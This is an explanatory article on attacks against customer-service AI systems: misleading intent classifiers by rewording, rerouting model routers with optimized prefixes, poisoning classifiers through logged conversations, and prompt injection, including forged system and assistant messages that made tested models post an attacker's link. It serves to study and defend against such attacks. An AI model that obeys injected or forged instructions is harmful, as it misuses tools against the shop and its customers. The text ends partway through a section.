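# Security risks of customer-service AI systems that combine intent classification, response generation and tool calls

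## How a customer-service AI system works

A customer-service AI system is software that answers a company's customers in writing or speech and carries out some of their requests. Many such systems combine three components. An intent classifier, a predictive model, assigns each customer message to a category of request, or intent, such as "refund" or "change email". A language model, the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, writes the reply. Tool calls let the software use the company's other systems, for example to look up an order or refund a payment. Salesforce, Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell platforms for assembling these components with little code.

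An attacker can target any component. The hand-offs, where one component passes text, a label or data to another, are also weak points because the receiving component usually acts on its input without checking the source.

### One message, from the customer to the log

Take an invented online shop that sells kitchen goods. Its system has three tools:

- `get_order(order_id)` returns the details of an order.
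- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back to the buyer.
- `change_email(account_id, new_email)` replaces the email address on an account.

An attacker who uses the email tool to change the address on a customer's account can take over the account, because the shop sends password-reset links to that address.

A customer reports that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The channel the message comes through (chat, email or phone) determines how much the shop knows about who sent it. In the chat window, the customer has normally logged in. An email identifies its sender only by an address, which a stranger can forge, and may also contain quoted text and attachments. On a phone call, the later components may get a transcript instead of the customer's voice. Google Cloud's *Agents* describes a voice setup with a "listener" model that turns audio into a transcript,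 a "thinking" model that follows instructions and runs tools, and a "speaker" model that talks. Microsoft says phone bots on its Copilot Studio platform accept keypad tones as well as speech.

Next, a separate input filter accepts or rejects the message before the language model acts on it. Many filters are also language models or classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, warns that attackers can fool these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

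The kettle message passes, and the intent classifier gives it an intent and a confidence score, such as "refund" at 0.93. According to Amazon's *ConfidenceScore*, the score in Lex, its bot-building service, expresses how confident the system is that the intent is correct. The same step usually picks out details, which the platforms call entities or slots. In Microsoft's *Design effective language understanding*, a request to book a flight to Paris next week yields one intent, booking a flight, and two entities, the destination and the date. In the kettle message, the entity is the order number.

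Routing then uses the predicted intent to choose the workflow, instructions and tools for the message. The shop's refund workflow loads the refund policy and offers `get_order` and `issue_refund`. Its email workflow offers `change_email` but first sends a code to the old address. The predicted intent therefore determines which actions the rest of the system can take during the conversation and which checks must come first.

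Once the workflow is chosen, retrieval software searches the shop's help articles, old tickets and customer notes, and copies the best matches into the context, which is all the text the language model reads before it answers. The context also includes the shop's instructions, the conversation and any tool results.

The language model can now answer, ask a question or propose a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that software executes against another system's API, the interface through which programs use that system. The model first requests the order. The record shows a $38 kettle that arrived on Tuesday, and the model writes:

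```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "48213",
    "amount": 38.00
  }
}
```

The model has no direct connection to the payment system, so the text it produces does not move money by itself. A separate program, the orchestrator, parses that text, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types, attaches a credential and sends the request to the payment API.

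Whose credential a tool call uses depends on the platform and the builder's choices. In Google's CX Agent Studio, such tools run with the permissions of the platform's service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Google Cloud's *OpenAPI tools* warns that a tool can therefore call functions that the end user has no right to call. Copilot Studio can use the credentials of either the end user or the employee who built the agent, and Microsoft enables both options by default. Microsoft cautions that if the agent uses the builder's credentials, an end user might retrieve information or take actions that only the builder's account permits.

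The invented shop's customers have no login on the payment system, so the shop's orchestrator uses a service account that can refund any order. The payment API receives a valid credential and an order number, but nothing in the request proves that the order belongs to the person in the chat. A builder can keep some values away from the model. Google's platform, for example, can copy the session ID directly from the session into a request. The shop could supply `account_id` the same way, or it could let the model fill it in from the conversation.

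The API returns a tool result, which may include any free text in the record, such as a delivery note or a gift message. The orchestrator adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product directors at Salesforce, trace the version of this loop in the company's Agentforce platform to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model reasons, acts, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. One customer message can set off several rounds. By Salesforce's count, even a simple exchange in the earlier version of Agentforce took at least three language-model calls, and a multi-step task took five or more.

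When the model has the information it needs, it drafts the reply. Agentforce checks that the draft is based on information from the tools or instructions and stays within the workflow's scope. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio lets the builder's own code change or replace the draft just before it is sent. The system then tells the customer that the refund is on its way and logs the messages, tool calls and results. Staff use the logs to find mistakes. Logged text from one customer can also affect how the system later treats another, if the shop lets retrieval search old tickets or retrains its classifier on past conversations.

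### Fixed workflows, model-led routing and hybrids

The oldest common design is a set of fixed workflows with a classifier in front. Kharrat and van Leuken describe these bots as decision trees in which the customer picks an option or types an answer, and a predictive model classifies the typed answers. They say the bot fails when a message matches none of its paths. Google's older platform, Dialogflow CX, works this way when a builder uses what Google calls flows. Google Cloud acknowledges that even then, intent classification may not be completely deterministic, but once the bot has identified an intent, the builder controls every step and reply.

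In the hypothetical shop, a fixed refund workflow would call `get_order`, compare the delivery date with the refund deadline, and then either pay the refund or refuse it with a pre-written message. A hostile message could send the workflow down the wrong branch or supply someone else's order number, but it could not add a branch that the developer had not written.

Vendors still sell this design to companies that want repeatable behavior. Copilot Studio offers three classifier options under the heading "classic". One, NLU+, uses a grammar-based model, and Microsoft (2025) recommends it for customer care centers, among other uses. This design is less flexible, however. The built-in classifier and the customizable Azure classifier each recognize only one intent per query, so a customer who asks for a refund and an email address change in one sentence has to ask twice.

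In the second arrangement, the language model does the routing itself. Microsoft says this is now the default in Copilot Studio. A language-model planner turns the message into an ordered list of steps and chooses tools largely by how well their names and descriptions match the request. The planner can handle two intents at once. CX Agent Studio has a similar design, in which a "steering" agent identifies the customer's goal and delegates to more specialized sub-agents.

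Agentforce groups its tools into subagents, which Salesforce called topics until April 2026. For each new customer message, a language model reads the descriptions of all the subagents and the conversation history, then selects a subagent. The history includes earlier tool calls and their results, so a note in an order record can influence which workflow runs next. This could not happen in a bot whose classifier read only the customer's latest message. Microsoft tells builders to test their tools thoroughly because the planner treats them as reliable functions. Such testing helps catch software faults, but it does not address the risk that a tool working correctly will return a record containing text written by a stranger.

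Hybrids came about when companies added a language model to a classifier-based bot they already had. Lex is a clear case. AWS's *Amazon Lex improves conversational accuracy with LLM-Assisted NLU* (2025) announced in June of that year that a language model would help where the standard classifier ran into difficulty. By November, as AWS's *Amazon Lex now supports LLMs as the primary option* (2025) reported, builders could put the language model first. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* sets out the two modes:

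- In Fallback mode, the classifier reads the message, and Lex turns to the language model if the confidence score is below the builder's threshold or if the classifier finds no match.
- In Primary mode, the language model reads the message by default.

In either mode, the language model must choose among the intents the builder configured and does not write the bot's replies. Builders can also use a built-in intent, listed in AWS's *Latest features*, that connects a Lex bot to Amazon's language-model agents and document collections.

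Google's CX Agent Studio, which Google Cloud presents as the evolution of Dialogflow CX, is a hybrid. Its steering agent can hand a conversation to an old Dialogflow CX flow and take it back when the flow finishes. Google Cloud's *Flow-based agents* recommends flows for strict sequences such as authentication, but advises using language models instead of flows to classify intents. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is also a hybrid.

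The boundaries between these arrangements have blurred. Salesforce's Agent Script, generally available since February 2026, puts fixed code back around a language model that used to make every decision, because identical requests could take different routes, which auditors could not accept. For security, it is useful to know which decisions the language model makes, which ones code makes and, in a hybrid, which component read the message. Under Lex's Fallback mode, the customer can influence this last point, since odd phrasing tends to lower a classifier's score and so sends the message to the language model.

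### Prompt injection

A language model receives the shop's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this. They compare it to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that the model follows against the operator's instructions. For example, a customer might write a chat message that looks like a notice from the shop's management lifting the refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places such text in a record, document or email that the model later reads, such as a product review or a courier's delivery note. The user may be honest and, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, is often the one harmed.

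Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect depends on whose conversation the text appears in. Suppose a customer hides instructions in a complaint, expecting the model to read them later when an employee asks for a summary of open tickets. The injection is indirect because the customer is a third party in the employee's session.

### Predictive and generative AI in the NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks first by the type of AI system. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers to inputs, and generative AI produces new content. The shop's intent classifier is predictive and the model that writes its replies is generative, so the two have different lists of known attacks. Vassilev and colleagues arrange both lists by what the attacker wants to achieve:

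| Attacker's goal | Attacks on predictive AI | Attacks on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: make the system unusable | Data, model and clean-label poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity: make it give wrong outputs | Evasion, including black-box evasion; data-side poisoning (targeted, backdoor, clean-label); clean-label backdoors; model poisoning | Direct and indirect prompt injection; data, backdoor and targeted poisoning; misaligned outputs |
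| Privacy: extract restricted information | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership and property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection; prompt and data extraction; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; training-data attacks |
| Misuse: get around the owner's restrictions | No category | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain: tamper before delivery | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

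Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model mislabels it. In black-box evasion, the attacker can only send queries and see the answers. Poisoning means tampering with a model or its training data. A backdoor is a planted pattern that triggers the wrong output whenever it appears, and a clean-label attack does not require control over the labels on the training examples. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. An energy-latency attack exhausts computing time, and a compromise of connected resources extracts private data from systems the model can reach.

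Anyone can attempt evasion or direct prompt injection through the shop's chat window, but poisoning requires some control over the training data, or over the model before the shop gets it.

The shop's system does not fit neatly into the two lists. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive work, as when a language model picks the intent in Lex's Primary mode. Such a component is open to prompt injection even though it outputs only a label. Neither list covers the case where a predictive model passes a wrong label to a generative one, which then follows the wrong instructions. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from NIST's newer project on security controls, also treats generative AI, predictive AI (with classification services as an example), single agents and multi-agent systems as different cases. A shop with a classifier, a language model and three tools would have to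 consult at least three of them.

### The attackers

A dishonest customer has a real account and a real order, so they pass every identity check, but they want something the shop does not owe them, usually money. They have what NIST calls query access, which means they can send the system messages and study its answers as often as the shop allows. They may try direct prompt injection, but a simple lie, such as claiming that a kettle arrived cracked, can work just as well and contains nothing for an input filter to detect.

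An impostor poses as a customer to take over the account or read its data. The `change_email` tool is the obvious target. The impostor's messages can look ordinary because the false part is the sender's identity. Email and phone suit this attacker better than a logged-in chat.

A third party can also attack the system without talking to it, by placing text in an email, a review, a shared document or a record field that the system reads. Vassilev and colleagues call the capability this requires "resource control". The attacker cannot see the conversation and may have to wait for someone else to trigger the attack, but the text then enters that person's authenticated session.

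One person can play more than one of these roles. In each role, the attacker gains by breaking an assumption that a component depends on.

| Hand-off | What passes | What the receiving component takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Channel to input filter | Message or transcript, with the sender's identity | The transcript is accurate and the sender is the account holder |
| Input filter to intent classifier | An accepted message | A message that passed the filter contains no attack |
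| Intent classifier to routing | Intent and confidence score | The label matches the request, and a high score means a correct label |
| Routing to language model | Instructions and a list of tools | This is the right workflow, and any check it requires has taken place |
| Retrieval to language model | Help articles, old tickets, customer notes | The text is information and contains no instructions |
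| Language model to orchestrator | Tool name and arguments | The customer asked for this action, and the order or account is theirs |
| Orchestrator to the shop's API | Request with the service account's credential | Whoever holds the credential may do this for this customer |
| The shop's API to language model | Tool result | The record is true, and no outsider wrote any of it |
| Language model to channel | Reply, with any links or images | The text is safe to display and matches what the tools did |
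| Log to retrieval or retraining | Past conversations and their labels | Old conversations are honest examples and safe to read again |

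## How the intent classifier can be misled

The kitchen shop's routing code receives an intent and a confidence score, and it acts on them without reading the message. The customer can influence both values through their choice of words.

### From scores to a workflow

A typical intent classifier starts by computing a raw score for every intent on its list. The more a message resembles the training examples for an intent, the higher the score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

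$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the raw score of intent *i* and *pᵢ* is its probability. The sum runs over every intent on the list, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is and adds that they will want their money back if it never comes. The classifier knows three intents:

| Intent | Score | Probability | Score after rewording | Probability after rewording |
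|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 2.0 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| Refund | 1.6 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| Account change | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The shop acts on a label only if its probability reaches a confidence threshold, here 0.5. The original message goes to the order-status workflow. If the customer moves the complaint to the front and this adds 0.6 to the refund score, the same request goes to the refund workflow, even though the other two scores are unchanged.

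If the rewording adds only about 0.22 to 0.55 to the refund score, no intent reaches 0.5 and the message goes to the shop's fallback, which might be a clarifying question, a human agent or, in Lex's Fallback mode, a language model. An attacker can therefore aim for the fallback as well as for another workflow. If the shop raised the threshold to 0.7, the attacker would have to add 1.4 to the refund score to reach the refund workflow. But the original message, at 0.54, would also miss that threshold, as would many other legitimate messages.

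Companies normally choose a threshold using ordinary traffic. Labels that score 0.9 may well be right nine times in ten on that traffic, but this accuracy does not carry over to messages written to get that score.

### When a wrong label becomes a security problem

Most of the intent classifier's mistakes only cause poor service. A customer who asks about a parcel and gets a question about refunds will be annoyed and try again. A wrong label becomes a security problem when the system uses it to decide which tools, instructions or identity checks apply to the rest of the conversation.

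Even then, misleading the classifier is pointless if the attacker can reach the same workflow by asking for it. Anyone may ask the shop for a refund. The attacker gains only if the wrong label brings weaker checks than the right one. Suppose the shop adds a "correct my details" workflow for customers who mistyped something at checkout. It gives this workflow `change_email` but leaves out the code to the old address, since fixing a typo looks harmless. An impostor who asks for a new email address has to enter the code, while one who describes the same change as a spelling correction does not. The classifier is now making an access decision that nobody meant to give it. (Some systems also accept requests that name a workflow directly, which skips the classifier altogether.)

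The label can also determine which data the system reads. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) describes a chatbot that matches each question to a query template, runs that query on a database and has a language model write up the results. A wrong match fetches the wrong records, which could leak data if the database doesn't separately check who is asking.

### Rewording and misspelling

Small changes to a query could mislead intent classifiers long before language models wrote the replies. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) reported that the models behind task-oriented assistants often changed their label after such changes. Training on adversarial examples helped substantially, as did adding training sentences that had been machine-translated into another language and back. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) studied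 attacks that alter one word of a sentence. Many successful attacks used the same word in different sentences, so an attacker who finds such a word can reuse it.

Spelling mistakes are the mildest test of an intent classifier, because honest customers make them too. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 downloadable language models as intent classifiers on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset of commands to a voice assistant. Among the models with competitive accuracy, typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 percentage points and that of the others by between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but its accuracy fell almost nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A company that chooses its classifier only by accuracy on clean text could easily pick one that performs much worse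 when customers make typos.

Typos seem less likely to mislead a classifier when the message is long. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of general decision models, typos in 20% of characters changed 16% of the decisions of a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6% of those of a model with 9 billion. For descriptions of medical cases, however, at most 3% of the smaller model's decisions changed, because enough of the repeated clues survived. A one-line chat message contains few clues, so typos may be more likely to change how it is classified.

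On a phone line, speech recognition can introduce errors into the text that the classifier reads. In 2018 Deepak Kumar and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Amazon's Alexa called skill squatting, which used malicious skills (Amazon's term for third-party voice apps). Alexa misheard certain words in consistent ways, so an attacker could give a malicious skill the name that Alexa tended to hear, and users who asked for the real skill would get the attacker's. An outsider cannot add a workflow to the kitchen shop's list, but a consistent mishearing would still send callers to the same wrong workflow.

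Tests with random errors understate what an attacker can do. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), corrupting 30% of the characters in a query lowered the accuracy of several routers by only about 1 to 1.4 points. Deliberate rewording does far more damage, because an attacker can try many versions and keep the ones that work.

Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) measured this in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, using classifiers that sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Two are small trained networks, one using the average activations over the whole prompt and the other using only those at the last token (a word or a piece of one). The training-free classifiers compare simple statistics of the activations with reference values for each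 class.

To attack the classifiers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks while a human reader could still recognize the mathematics. The easy version borrowed programming vocabulary, the medium version also changed the structure, and the hard version presented the problem as a bug report. The table gives the percentage of problems that each classifier still labeled as mathematics. The classifiers in the first four rows use activations from Qwen3-32B, and in the last two rows a language model classified the prompt directly.

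| Classifier | Original | Easy disguise | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, whole-prompt average | 87 | 12 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Trained, last token | 97 | 62 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Training-free, size of activations | 98 | 92 | 81 | 0 |
| Training-free, direction of activations | 97 | 65 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | not reported | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 98 | 98 | 64 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the trained classifiers' collapse to how they learn. Training draws a boundary between the kinds of text in the examples, and programming words move a mathematics problem across it. The most robust of the small classifiers uses only the overall size of the activations, which is too crude for telling programming languages apart. It scored 57% on that task, while the trained classifiers scored at least 98%. It was also much less robust on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where even the easy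 disguise cut its score from 93% to 36%.

None of these prompts came from customers, and three broad subjects are easier to separate than a shop's intents. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a similar attack on datasets closer to customer service, including Banking77, a collection of questions to a bank. The attack first identifies the words that most strongly mark each intent. GPT-4o then adds the marker words of a wrong intent to a message, or replaces the right intent's marker words with them. Replacement is the less convincing test, because a message that loses the words that made it a refund request may no longer be one, and the new label may be correct. Einolghozati and colleagues had already warned that automated changes can alter a query's meaning.

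*RL-ADA* (2026) describes a more natural disguise. One AI system plays a bank customer and tries to make another, the support agent, choose the wrong tool. In one conversation, the customer had a duplicate charge to dispute but wondered aloud whether they had ordered two drinks by accident. The agent looked up the account and transferred the call to a human when it should have filed a dispute. The customer succeeded mostly in ambiguous cases like this one, and the agent was almost always right when the request was clear. Transferring an ambiguous call to a person is a safe mistake, but someone who could trigger such transfers at will could fill the queue for human staff.

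### Requests that fit no intent, or several

A customer asks the kitchen shop whether a pan works on an induction hob. None of the three intents fits, so all the raw scores are low, say −3 for order status and −5 for each of the others. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so order status gets a probability of 0.79 and clears the threshold because the other two intents fit even worse.

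Researchers call messages that fit none of a classifier's intents out-of-scope. In 2019 Larson and colleagues published CLINC150, a dataset for testing whether classifiers recognize such messages. According to *The Hidden States Cookbook*, it has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Larson and colleagues found that the classifiers of the time handled the known intents well but had difficulty recognizing out-of-scope queries. An attacker can use an out-of-scope message to reach a workflow whose instructions were written for other requests. The language model then has to respond without instructions that fit the message, while it has access to that workflow's tools.

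Messages with several intents cause a related problem, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Chen and colleagues tested this by interleaving mathematics and code in known proportions. Ideally, a prompt that is 30% mathematics would get a probability of 0.3 for mathematics. With activations from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the best training-free method had a typical error of about 0.1, and the two trained classifiers had errors of roughly 0.18 to 0.27. The classifier that uses only the last token was the most sensitive to which subject came first, which the sender of a message controls.

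A customer might ask the shop for a refund and an email change in one message, and the classifier might return "refund". The refund workflow still receives the whole message. If that workflow offers only `get_order` and `issue_refund`, the model cannot change the email address. But some builders find it simpler to give every workflow all the tools, and then the model can change the address without going through the email workflow's check.

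### Routers that choose between language models

Companies also use classifiers, called model routers, to decide which language model should answer. A router estimates how hard a message is, then sends easy messages to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Routers use the same score and threshold mechanism described above, and several groups have attacked them.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a short string of tokens that raises the difficulty score of any message it precedes. The search starts with a string of identical tokens. Each step picks a random position, tries 32 random replacements there and keeps whichever version scores highest. The search ran for at most 100 steps, which took between 6 and 31 minutes on average depending on the router, and the resulting string could be reused on any query. Across four open-source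 routers and three sets of test questions, adding such a string moved 73% to 100% of the queries meant for the cheap model to the expensive one.

These figures assume that the attacker can compute the router's score, but strings prepared on one router also worked on others, including commercial ones. Most of the strings are gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text would catch them. Shafran and colleagues got around such a filter by making the search favor natural-looking text.

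Besides raising the bill, attackers can try to push queries toward the weaker model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack. One router normally sent half of a set of harmful requests to the weaker model. An optimized prefix raised that to 96%, and the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%. The other routers were harder to push in this direction. On a second router, the share of harmful answers rose only from 45% to 52%, and on a third the same method had no effect. This is a danger for customer-service systems because the weaker model may also follow injected instructions more readily.

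Zhang and colleagues built a detector that compares each new query with known normal ones. It caught every attack they tried, but they tested only attack methods that already existed. It also wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. At that rate, a shop that receives 10,000 messages a day could block up to 250 legitimate ones.

Results from a deployed system are less dramatic. In *HyDRA*, Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) describe the router that Microsoft runs for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They took 50 simple prompts that normally go to cheap models and added one sentence claiming that the task needed deep reasoning and complex debugging. The router sent 12% of them to a top-tier model, and the average cost rose to about 3.6 times the original. A full-precision version of the router sent 34% to a top-tier model. A human reviewer compared 30 pairs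 of prompts and found that the added text never changed the task.

Copilot normally keeps the chosen model until it has to condense the conversation, so one successful sentence can affect many later turns. Garg and colleagues knew of no real-world use of the attack. Their sentences were deliberately simple, unlike Shafran and colleagues' optimized strings, so 12% is better read as a minimum.

### Poisoning through the logs

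Customers' wording changes over time, and logged conversations are a free source of fresh training examples. If the shop retrains its classifier on these conversations, some of the training data comes from attackers.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual way to plant a backdoor. The attacker randomly selects part of the training set, inserts a trigger such as a particular word into each example and changes the label to the one they want. The proportion of altered examples is the poisoning rate. The finished classifier performs well on normal text, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor.

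If the shop labels its training data by how conversations turned out, a customer can supply both the text and the label, even though they cannot edit the training file. An attacker could open many conversations that pair an odd phrase with a genuine spelling correction, and let each one finish normally. The logs would then link that phrase to "correct my details", the workflow without the identity check. If the shop retrains on 20,000 conversations, 100 planted ones would be a poisoning rate of 0.5%. There is little public evidence on how many it would take to shift a customer-service classifier, and the attacker would also have to guess when the shop retrains.

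*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) raises the same concern about routers that learn from production results, and adds that this feedback loop can go wrong even without an attacker. If a router keeps sending one type of request to a model that handles it badly, later training data will contain few examples of other models handling it well. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, and the routers it reviews all learned from fixed datasets.

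How easily users can mislead a classifier through its training data depends heavily on where the labels come from. Copilot's router was trained on about 50,000 queries from users who had agreed to share their data, but its labels came mainly from a separate language model that compared a cheap and an expensive answer to each query. Users could therefore influence the training text but could not directly choose the labels.

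In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes recording where components and data come from, and restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The second control is hard to apply to a customer chat window, which has to accept text from strangers. A shop can still apply it to retraining by having staff check the labels on logged conversations before adding them to the training set.

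### Replacing the classifier with a language model

Small classifiers fail in many of these experiments because they classify messages by their vocabulary. Large language models interpret messages more accurately, so an obvious remedy is to use one to choose the workflow, as Copilot Studio and Agentforce already do.

There is good evidence that a language model is harder to mislead than a trained classifier. GPT-5 correctly labeled 98% of the problems with the medium disguise in Chen and colleagues' test, while the trained classifiers correctly labeled less than 1%. A language model can also detect that a message contains two requests or fits none of the listed intents. But GPT-5 still mislabeled about a third of the hardest problems, and GPT-5 Nano mislabeled two-thirds. Newer models probably do better. However, a company that has to route every message will prefer a small, fast model, so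 Nano's result may be more relevant to it.

Language models are not always more accurate than small trained networks on ordinary messages either. When Chen and colleagues tested classification into seven branches of mathematics, Qwen3-32B averaged 61% when prompted directly, while a small network trained on the same model's activations averaged 79%. A shop's list of intents also contains similar categories, such as refund, return and exchange.

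Replacing the old classifier with a general-purpose language model also adds a weakness that the classifier barely had, because the model is trained to follow instructions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that a user may simply write into the message how the router should classify it. In Agentforce, a stranger can do the same through a note in an order record. Routers that turn text into scores lack this training. Shafran and colleagues put a plain instruction in front of each query, telling such a router to treat it as complex, and this mostly failed. In Garg and colleagues' test, a fake system notice demanding a top-tier model worked on 2% of prompts, compared with 12% for the sentence full of difficult-sounding terms.

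The classifier's confidence score can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that direct calls to a language model are hard to calibrate, so a stated 0.9 may not correspond to being right nine times in ten. A poorly calibrated score is a weak basis for deciding which messages to send to a person.

Using one model for both routing and replying also removes a safeguard. Suppose a hostile message gets past a separate classifier one time in ten and past the reply model one time in ten. If the failures were independent, the message would get past both one time in a hundred. With a single model, wording that succeeds at routing will often succeed again at the reply, so the rate could approach one in ten. Real components are never fully independent, and the same rewording may also get past an input filter, so the benefit of separation is smaller than this calculation suggests.

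Neither kind of router is reliable enough to decide which security checks apply. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends basing routing on information that the application controls, such as the account type or a task type declared by the calling program. In the kitchen shop, the most useful change would be to make `change_email` itself require the code sent to the old address, whichever workflow calls it, so that an impostor who misleads the classifier would still need the code.

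## When two components read the same message differently

A customer-service system can fail even when every component works correctly, if the component that approves a message reads different text from the component that acts on it. When a classifier picks the wrong workflow, by contrast, at least one component has made a mistake that someone can find and correct.

Suppose the kitchen shop accepts complaints by email. Many emails contain two versions of the message, one formatted and one in plain text. The shop's input filter reads the formatted version, which staff also see, and finds a polite complaint about a cracked kettle. The language model receives the plain version because it contains no formatting code, and this version asks for refunds on three other orders. The filter was right about the text it read, but nothing checked the text the model acted on.

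### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, had a chatbot on its website for general questions. In 2025 Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a security company, found that visitors could get around its content checks by rewriting their own conversation.

Eurostar's chat window was a simple program in the visitor's browser, according to Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026). It sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server on every turn, according to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Some messages carried a cryptographic signature, a code meant to show that they had passed the content checks, but the server properly checked only the most recent messages, as TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reported. An attacker could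 therefore send a harmless new message and change an earlier one to say something the check would have rejected. The server would approve the new message, and the model would then read the whole conversation, including the altered message.

Donald also got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. He made it write replies containing web code that ran in the chat window, and he found that the server accepted invented conversation IDs such as "hello".

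He did not show that an attacker could read another customer's data or make the chatbot take an action. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts or internal systems (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). The company has since fixed the flaws. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Eurostar did not answer the researchers' first report, sent on June 11, 2025, and at one point accused them of blackmail.

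Some specialists thought Pen Test Partners had exaggerated the findings it published in December 2025. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models against attacks, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. The web code ran only in the browser of the person who had asked for it. Some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. Someone who gets past the content check on a chatbot without tools or private data can only make it write different text.

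This criticism is fair as far as the harm to Eurostar's customers goes. Pen Test Partners itself said the problems were not desperately serious. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the firm warned that they could become so if Eurostar later used the chatbot for bookings or account access. The same flaw would matter much more in the kitchen shop, where the model can propose refunds.

### Forged history in chatbots with tools

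Many small businesses add a chatbot to their website using a third-party plugin. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 such plugins and found that eight of them, used by about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine.

A forged history can do more than an ordinary chat message because each message in a model's context has a role label. "System" marks the operator's instructions, "assistant" marks the model's earlier replies and "user" marks what the customer wrote. AI companies train their models to give system messages the most authority and to resist users who try to override them. This defense depends on the labels being correct. Seven of the eight plugins let a visitor add messages under both the system and assistant labels, and the eighth let a visitor forge only assistant messages.

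Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. Simply asking the chatbot for its system prompt worked on 1% of them. A forged system message worked on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%.

The researchers tested attacks on tools only in their own simulation of a shop chatbot that could send notifications to staff. The attacker's goal was to make the chatbot post a link of their choosing in a channel that the whole company reads. The table shows how often this worked when the system prompt told the model not to do anything outside its role. They ran each test ten times per model.

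| Models | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary customer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (five models) | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Anthropic (three models) | Not possible | 90% | 40% |
| Google Gemini (three models) | Not possible | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 never posted the link when the instruction came in a customer message, but posted it all ten times when the instruction was labeled as an assistant message. The Gemini models posted it either way, so the forged history made no difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant. Still, a model has little basis for telling a convincing forgery with the right label from a real message.

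Website owners were unlikely to notice such an attack because none of the affected plugins showed any sign of it in the owner's dashboard. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, the maker of the most popular plugin moved message handling to its server by December. Another developer replied that some features relied on modifying messages. That plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery.

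### Emails and addresses with two meanings

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, looked for similar flaws in customer-service agents and presented his research at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. In a few weekends, the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a wide range of attacks, including forged sender addresses and poisoned help pages. Two of its cases depend entirely on two components reading the same thing differently.

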